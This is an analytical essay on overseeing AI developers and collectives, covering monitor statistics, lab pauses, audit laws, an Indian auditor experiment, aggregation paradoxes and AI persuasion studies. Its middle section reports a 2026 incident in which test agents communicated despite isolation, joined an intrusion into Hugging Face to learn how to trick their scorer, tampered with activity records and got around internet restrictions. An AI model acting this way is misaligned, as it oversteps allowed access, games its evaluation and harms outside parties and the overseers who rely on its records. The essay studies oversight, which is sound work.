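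"Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At this level, an AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the highest level, the AI works with no person involved, and Anthropic found no such work in what it measured. Anthropic calls its index a prototype. The 26% is the company's estimate of its own automation, based on Slack messages and other internal records and rated by its own models.

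A program screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. It passes about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, to human reviewers.

These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors miss. If all 21,000 blocks were correct and the screening program caught 99% of harmful actions, about 210 others got through that month.

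Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers these figures conservative, because it classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Outsiders can't check these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

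### Who can stop whom

A developer's board has the legal power to stop almost anything the company does, but it may be unable to use that power if the staff object. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days because the directors could not run the company without them.

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a model's release. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. These arrangements separate some control from profits, although directors and trustees still get most of their information about the company from the managers they oversee.

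Release thresholds are meant to settle hard cases in advance. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, needs sufficient safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. Safety staff review the evidence and make a recommendation, but top management decides. Thresholds that apply at release do little about agents that the company uses internally months before then.

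Outside evaluators can embarrass an AI developer, but they have no power to stop it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are known to be hard to get. The criticism was useful, but Anthropic did not have to act on it.

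### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests communicated with each other, although the company meant them to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the rest.

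OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for about a week. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had many of the protections that would have helped, including safeguards for the models it offers to customers and programs that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that neither was switched on for these tests. In later tests, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold under the set-up that customers use. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team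 more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, because the company had since improved its monitoring with hindsight.

An internal team had also noticed the problem early, in late May, when it saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. They fixed the immediate fault, and the tests resumed.

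Törnberg uses the incident to illustrate an old finding that an organisation's formal structure can drift away from what its members actually do. The agents developed their own conventions and division of labour alongside the official arrangement. A rule that agents must work alone only describes the intended set-up unless a person watches for breaches and has the authority to stop the work.

OpenAI's changes deal with this directly. It now has clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The last rule may be the best because responders should now pause when they are uncertain. In early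 July, the tests continued while nobody understood what had happened.

### An outside investigation on agreed terms

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts and, except where they note otherwise in their report, redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The researchers took no payment. Platformer points out that OpenAI did all this voluntarily, since American law did not require it to publish so much detail.

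The agreement limited the investigators to the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI alone therefore judged whether the agents would behave that way again.

METR calls for outside researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for the industry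 to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, used the same phrase and added that it might be the last. The problem does not seem specific to OpenAI, since the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents within the past month.

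### Pausing when rivals don't

Anthropic once promised to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate, until it had better ones. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

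In a June 2026 report, Anthropic called for an option for several leading companies in different countries to pause together on terms that others can verify. According to The State of AI, the company declined to commit to pausing alone because this would do little except change who leads. The same article notes that many people find this self-serving.

A calculation helps separate the sound part of the argument from the weak part. Suppose two rival companies each have a 4% chance per year of causing an accident that would cost both companies $60 billion each, and either could cut its own risk to 1% by pausing to add safeguards.

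| | Chance of an accident | Expected saving per company | Assumed cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 7.8% | | |
| One pauses | 5.0% | $1.7 billion | $3 billion for the one that pauses |
| Both pause | 2.0% | $3.5 billion | $1 billion each |

Pausing costs a company more if it pauses alone, because customers go to its rival. In this example, pausing alone loses money, while a joint pause is profitable for both companies. Each would still prefer that the other pause alone, which is why verification matters.

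But one company pausing alone also removes more than a third of the total risk, so "little else" understates the effect. Whether Anthropic is right depends on where the danger comes from. If each company's own agents are the danger, as in July, a company that pauses makes everyone safer. If the danger comes mainly from whichever company has the most capable system, a careful leader that pauses may only let a careless rival take the lead.

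OpenAI did pause alone that summer. In August it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It moved staff to security and alignment work and reported significant cost and delays to its research. In September it announced another pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the September pause to an agent that got around an internet restriction on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

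These pauses show that stopping is possible despite competition. But they came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI alone decided how long they would last. If the Press Trust of India correctly reported the trigger, the September failure happened only 23 days after the largest run restarted, so the August improvements had left gaps.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that, as a first step, Anthropic would embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

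Access like this would be much better than six days and a fixed scope. The evaluators could notice something like the late May warning while there was still time to act on it. However, the company would choose them and could presumably end the arrangement, so an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to soften bad news. Reporting a problem also doesn't stop it, unless the evaluators can take it to someone who can.

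In response, Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured relying on independent evaluators and advisers. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The July incident is evidence against leaving everything to the companies, since the company involved had a strong interest in avoiding such an attack and still missed it for a week. Rivals that privately agreed to hold back their products might breach competition law, so governments would probably have to set or at least approve the terms of a slowdown.

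### A voluntary accord and the first audit laws

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law. As of late November, Congress had not passed bills that would require independent audits or create ways to shut down dangerous systems, according to Tam's *United States*.

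California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

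It's debatable whether the July incident would count as a critical incident under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main types, including theft of a model, loss of control that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. Nobody was hurt in July. Agents did try to tamper with records of what they had done, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A law meant to produce evidence about risks should make clear whether an incident like this counts.

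Illinois went further with a law that its governor signed on July 6, days before the intrusion. From 2028, AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts. The auditor must judge whether the company substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state.

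Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines on colluding firms have to exceed what the firms gain by colluding. These penalties are unlikely to exceed what a company could gain by cutting corners, because even the smallest company covered takes in $1 million every 18 hours. Publishing an audit with unfavorable findings may hurt a company more than the fine.

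Australia announced a similar plan on November 10 that includes a dedicated regulator, rapid incident reports and mandatory independent evaluations. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, attributes the decision to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for national health insurance statistics. The government expected to legislate in early 2027 and had not yet specified the penalties.

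### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares the new AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison offers limited reassurance because companies usually choose and pay the accountants who check their books. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how this arrangement affects auditors' honesty.

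Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

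They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system. The other half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.

2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and nothing from the plant.

3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same plants, soon after the audit.

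4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors failed to report most violations of the legal limit on airborne particles. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Among 100 plants, auditors would have reported at least 52 of the 59 violators as compliant. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

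Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the payment and checking arrangements caused the improvement, because the people and their skills were the same.

A separate survey at the end of the experiment found that the plants' emissions had also fallen by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. This matters because a reform could easily improve reports without reducing emissions.

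Checking one reading in five can be enough because an auditor doesn't know which ones the engineers will repeat. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, the chance that the engineers repeat none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But inspecting more often seems to be a poor substitute for them. The same four economists reported a related experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), in which the regulator doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen plants and compliance rose only slightly. They argue that this was because the regulator already sent its inspectors to the plants it suspected most, and the extra random visits found fewer extreme violators. Random selection is therefore useful for assigning auditors, because it breaks their dependence on the plant, but using it to decide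 which plants to inspect can waste what a regulator already knows.

### What AI audits would have to change

The Illinois law and the investigation at OpenAI each have some of the features that worked in Gujarat.

| Feature | Gujarat reform | Illinois audits from 2028 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Company hires the auditor | By agreement with OpenAI |
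| Payment | Fixed fee from a common fund | Company pays the auditor it hires | None |
| Repeat checks by others | 20% of measurements | None among the listed requirements | None |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | None among the listed requirements | None |
| Scope | Set by the regulator | Set by law | By agreement with OpenAI |

Illinois bans financial conflicts of interest, but an auditor hired by a company has one if they hope to be rehired the next year. The law could keep its other terms but have the state appoint the auditors and pay them from a fund that companies pay into. Unpaid investigators avoid this conflict, but they still depend on the company for access, and a nonprofit can't examine every large developer every year without funding.

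Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few organisations can competently examine an advanced AI system, and some of their staff may want jobs at the companies they audit. A random draw among three qualified teams would often send the same team back to the same company, but it would still stop the company from picking the friendliest one.

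Repeat checks are also harder because "substantial compliance" isn't a number an engineer can measure again. But much of an AI audit could consist of repeatable checks. A second team could rerun a sample of the safety tests on the same model, or plant harmless rule-breaking actions among the agents' work and count how many the monitors catch. It could also check whether the monitors were on during a randomly chosen week of internal testing, which would have exposed the gap at OpenAI before July.

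## Whether the limits of human rationality cap the result

Better pay and random assignment can make auditors more honest, but they don't give auditors more time or a quicker grasp of what they audit. The same goes for the volunteers who rate notes, the engineers who watch agents and the legislators who set fines. If these people's limited time and understanding are the main constraint on safety, better rules may not help much.

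The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon made the limits of human rationality central to the study of decisions in the 1950s. He argued that nobody has the knowledge, attention or computing power to compare all their options and pick the best, as economists usually assumed people did. In his account of bounded rationality, people search until they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for instance, may decide to take the first offer above $300,000. A tired reviewer does much the same by approving a change as soon as nothing in it looks wrong.

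Economists in public choice, the field that studies politics, add that people may have little reason to try to overcome these limits. Anthony Downs made this argument about voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose the better of two policies is worth $1,000 to a voter who has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The voter can expect to gain at most a hundredth of a cent by studying the policies.

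The objection that these limits cap what a collective can achieve comes in three versions.

1. A collective can be no wiser than its human members. Votes and averages can't remove a misconception that most members share.

2. People cannot check what machines produce. A reviewer reads no faster when the output doubles, and an excellent machine is of limited use if nobody can tell its work from that of a faulty one.

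3. People choose the goals and the rules, and they choose badly. Perfect monitoring and enforcement would then make everyone follow a bad rule.

### Traders who bid at random

Markets provide the best-known evidence that a group can be wiser than its members. In a double auction, buyers can make bids and sellers can name prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in such auctions with programs that made random offers, without learning or strategy. Buyers could bid anything from zero up to what the good was worth to them, and sellers could ask for anything from their cost up to a fixed maximum.

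Economists measure how well a market works by the share of the possible gains from trade that it achieves. Suppose two sellers have one ticket each, which cost them $2 and $5, and three buyers value a ticket at $10, $8 and $4. The largest possible gain is 10 + 8 − 2 − 5 = $11. If the $4 buyer gets a ticket instead of the $8 buyer, the gain is only $7, and the market is 64% efficient. Gode and Sunder's random traders came close to 100% efficiency.

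This works because random bids still contain information. The $10 buyer bids more than $4 on 60% of attempts, and the $4 buyer never does, so tickets tend to go to the people who value them most, even though none of the traders intends this.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that the traders in the experiment were more rational than they seem. Gode and Sunder described the limit on bids as a budget that the market imposes. But a real market can't limit a buyer's budget to what the good is worth to her, because only she knows that value. In effect, the programs refused to trade at a loss, which is a kind of rationality. When Gode and Sunder removed the limit, the market was no longer efficient.

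Prices didn't stabilize with random traders either. Gjerstad and Shachat put the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period at 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that did some simple learning from past offers. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, states the general point more carefully than the 1993 paper did, saying that only some market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence.

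Even so, a market of unsophisticated traders, who know only what a ticket is worth to them and refuse to overpay, does almost as well as an expert planner could. The first version of the objection is therefore false as a general claim, because good rules can replace a lot of intelligence when each member already has the one fact the rules depend on.

That condition often fails outside the auction. Someone who hires an AI agent may not know what its work is worth until months later. Unlike the pricing agents, the random traders also couldn't learn to hold back supply, and their trades affected nobody else. Efficiency here means satisfying whatever the buyers want, so a double auction for stolen passwords could be 100% efficient.

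Groups that have to find out a fact, by contrast, need members who make different mistakes, as the physicians and models did in the pooled diagnoses. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, people in a network who keep exchanging opinions reliably reach a consensus, but it tracks the truth only if influence is spread widely enough. Otherwise, a few prominent members can entrench an error.

An AI model that everybody consults could easily become such a member. Suppose that each week, everyone in a group moves 10% of the way toward one model's answer, which never changes. The gap between the group's average opinion and that answer then shrinks by 10% a week. After 22 weeks less than a tenth of the gap is left, even though nobody gave the model much weight in any one week.

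### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Some of a group's failures would occur even if all its members were perfectly rational. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with an example from legal scholars about a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges vote as follows.

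| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it and that the defendant isn't liable. A different majority supports each premise, and only judge 3 belongs to both.

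This isn't rare. If each judge is equally likely to say yes or no to each premise, and all votes are independent, the court contradicts itself in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. The figure approaches 25% as the group grows.

List and Pettit proved that a better voting system can't fully solve the problem. No method can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it must work for any combination of consistent members, count all members equally and apply the same rule to every question. The proof doesn't assume that the members are human, so a court of three flawless machines could contradict itself in the same way.

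Groups can escape by giving up one of these conditions. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the contradiction can't arise if the members can be seated in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. If judge 2 had said no to both premises, for example, the order 3, 1, 2 would work, and the majority would consistently find a contract, no breach and no liability. But a group can't rely on its members' views to fit this pattern.

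Otherwise the group must either vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether an agent may send a file, which requires that the agent has permission and that the recipient is correct. Each reviewer judges each point correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| | Reviewers vote on each point | Reviewers vote on the conclusion |
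|---|---|---|
| Both points are true: chance of approval | 80% | 70% |
| Only one point is true: chance of approval | 9% | 7% |

Voting on each point lets more legitimate files through, while voting on the conclusion stops more illegitimate ones. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to stop a legitimate file or let an illegitimate one through. More intelligent reviewers would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but they would still have to choose a voting method for cases where they disagree.

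### Advice that makes the decision worse

A collective that includes capable machines can know more than its human members, but people might still make it worse when they try to check it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

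This is a strict comparison. On average, the combinations beat people working alone, so the AI usually helped the person even when the person didn't help the AI. MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone teaches, reports that combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on content-creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems tested are much weaker than current ones.

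A fairly good reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, which fixes 50 answers, but also overrules 8% of the 900 correct answers, which makes 72 wrong. Together they make 122 errors, compared with 100 for the model alone.

As models improve, it becomes harder for a human reviewer to avoid adding more errors than they remove. If the model gets only 10 of 1,000 answers wrong and the reviewer still catches half of those errors, wrongly changing just 5 of the 990 correct answers cancels the gain. However, this comparison assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the reviewer replaces the model's answer. A reviewer who can only send work back causes delays instead of new errors, and the delays can be well worth it if one of the errors caught would have been a disaster.

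The opposite mistake is to accept advice too readily. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, but the radiologists could check them against the scans. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

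People who rely on machines may also lose the skill they need to check them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't much faster. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

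These results suggest that people check machines badly when they see the machine's answer first, when the machine is usually right, and when they have stopped practising, not that people cannot check machines at all. The physicians whose diagnoses were pooled avoided the first problem by answering on their own.

### Twice the code and about the same number of failures

The volume of work to review is a separate problem from reviewers' skill. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The study uses records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them.

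The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They consider the direction of the effect well supported but its exact size uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

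Review changed much more than the number of visible failures did.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

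Human review grew in absolute terms. If the company had 100 changes before, people reviewed 89 of them and commented on 39. Of the later 310 changes, they reviewed about 211 and commented on about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also counts against the view that less human review must quickly lead to more failures.

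It is weaker evidence that the code was safe. Developers reverse a change when they notice something has broken, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well equipped for AI, with no limits on spending for the tools.

The companies that build AI face the same pressure with higher stakes. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also found that as output grew in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code, and far fewer on code from fleets of automated accounts. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

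### Why everyone may skip the check

Reviewers may skip checks even when they have the time and skill to make them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, although everyone would be better off if they all cooperated.

Suppose Ann and Ben both add machine-written entries to a manual they share. Each can spend three hours checking their own entries, which removes errors that would otherwise waste two hours of Ann's time and two hours of Ben's. The table shows the hours each gains or loses compared with no checking.

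| | Ben checks | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| Ann checks | Ann +1, Ben +1 | Ann −1, Ben +2 |
| Ann skips | Ann +2, Ben −1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben checks, Ann gains two hours by skipping and one by checking. If Ben skips, Ann breaks even by skipping and loses an hour by checking. So she is an hour better off skipping, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. They both skip and gain nothing, although each would have gained an hour if both had checked. In Hila's notation, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 2, 1, 0 and −1 here, so T > R > P > S.

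The loss from skipping a check grows with the number of people who use the manual, but the temptation to skip it stays the same. With 100 users, each person's check takes three hours and saves the group 200, of which the person who does it still gets only two.

Hila thinks the habit can become hard to leave, a condition the paper calls lock-in. In the model, the value of a way of working to one person is

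value = quality / effort + r × n

n is the number of people who work the same way, and r is what a person gains from each of them, for instance through shared tools and expectations. Suppose careful work has a quality of 95 and takes 10 hours, while delegated work has a quality of 90 and takes 2. Leaving r aside, careful work is worth 95/10 = 9.5 and delegated work is worth 90/2 = 45. If errors spread until the quality of delegated work falls to 40, it is still worth 40/2 = 20, so nobody returns to careful work.

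Dividing quality by effort makes sense for a routine memo, but when errors are dangerous it can give absurd results, such as preferring a less reliable parachute because it was packed in a fifth of the time. Hila expects many people to vary their effort with the stakes, and some to keep checking because they care about understanding the material. The paper has no data on how common these types are. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company would fit the model, but they could also have come from reviewers who ran out of time.

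In the table, skipping saves Ann one hour, so an employer who inspects a random tenth of the entries can deter it with a penalty equivalent to more than ten hours of her work each time an inspection reveals it. Ann and Ben could also agree to check and hold each other to it, which is easier for two people who work together than for 100 strangers. Hila therefore expects rules from organisations to matter most in large groups.

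### Machines that out-argue experts

Rules and inspections help only if the people who set them make reasonable choices, and those people can be persuaded. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems persuade people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

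The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
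| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. In a separate experiment, people who talked to an AI gave about three times as much extra money to a charity as people who talked to professional fundraisers.

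The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was just as persuasive as the coached debaters. Under these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive.

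The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

When the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers in writing, so a friend or trusted colleague might do better against a machine than the debaters did.

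### When the governed can persuade the governors

Even temporary persuasion can change the result of a vote held soon afterward. Suppose a community of 100 people is about to vote on a proposal to let AI agents work without approval, and 60 are against it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 48% of participants who began as opponents became supporters after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If an AI talks to 25 of the community's 60 opponents and converts 12, the proposal passes by 52 to 48. A human persuader who did as well as the best human group in the study would convert eight or nine, and the proposal would fail. People who have to live with a rule may well be harder to persuade than survey participants, but even a smaller effect could change the result of a close vote.

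How exposed a collective is depends on how its machines can communicate with the people who control them. Community Notes is fairly well protected, partly by accident. Its 280-character limit allows only about 45 words, close to the limit at which the AI lost its advantage over the debaters, and a note's writer can't follow up with a rater who hesitates. Wikipedia decides by open discussion, which gives a fluent and tireless participant much more room. Its ban on generated text covers articles, so the discussions need separate protection.

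AI developers are probably the most exposed. Their engineers work with the agents all day, ask them to explain their own results, and may ask them whether a warning is serious. This matters even without deliberate deception, because a model that has learned to give explanations people accept will tend to get its work approved, whether or not the work is good.

The problem extends to the laws on AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people talk to these models every week, and the companies have a strong interest in how governments regulate them. This is a new form of the public-choice problem in which a small group with a lot at stake has more influence than a large public with little reason to pay attention.

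The third version of the objection is the hardest to answer. An outside test can show that a forecast was wrong or that a program crashes, but no similar test can show whether a community should want what it has voted for. The people who would have to notice the mistake are also the ones the machine has persuaded.

Downs's argument about voters is less of a problem than it looks, because many people vote with others in mind. If the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome is worth $10,000 to a voter who counts everyone's gain. But that voter can still be wrong about which policy is better.

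### Checking a sample

Reviewers can find out whether the work is generally sound without reading all of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI developers. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from an AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behavior, but they don't have to explain what goes on inside the model, which nobody in the industry can fully do. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they understand it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.

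Sampling is good at catching common failures. If staff don't understand 10% of their projects, an auditor who examines 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that they don't understand. If they don't understand 1%, the chance is only 18%. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that affects one project in a thousand, the auditor would have to examine about 3,000. Sampling therefore answers the objection that people can't keep up with the volume of work, but it offers little protection against a single rare catastrophe.

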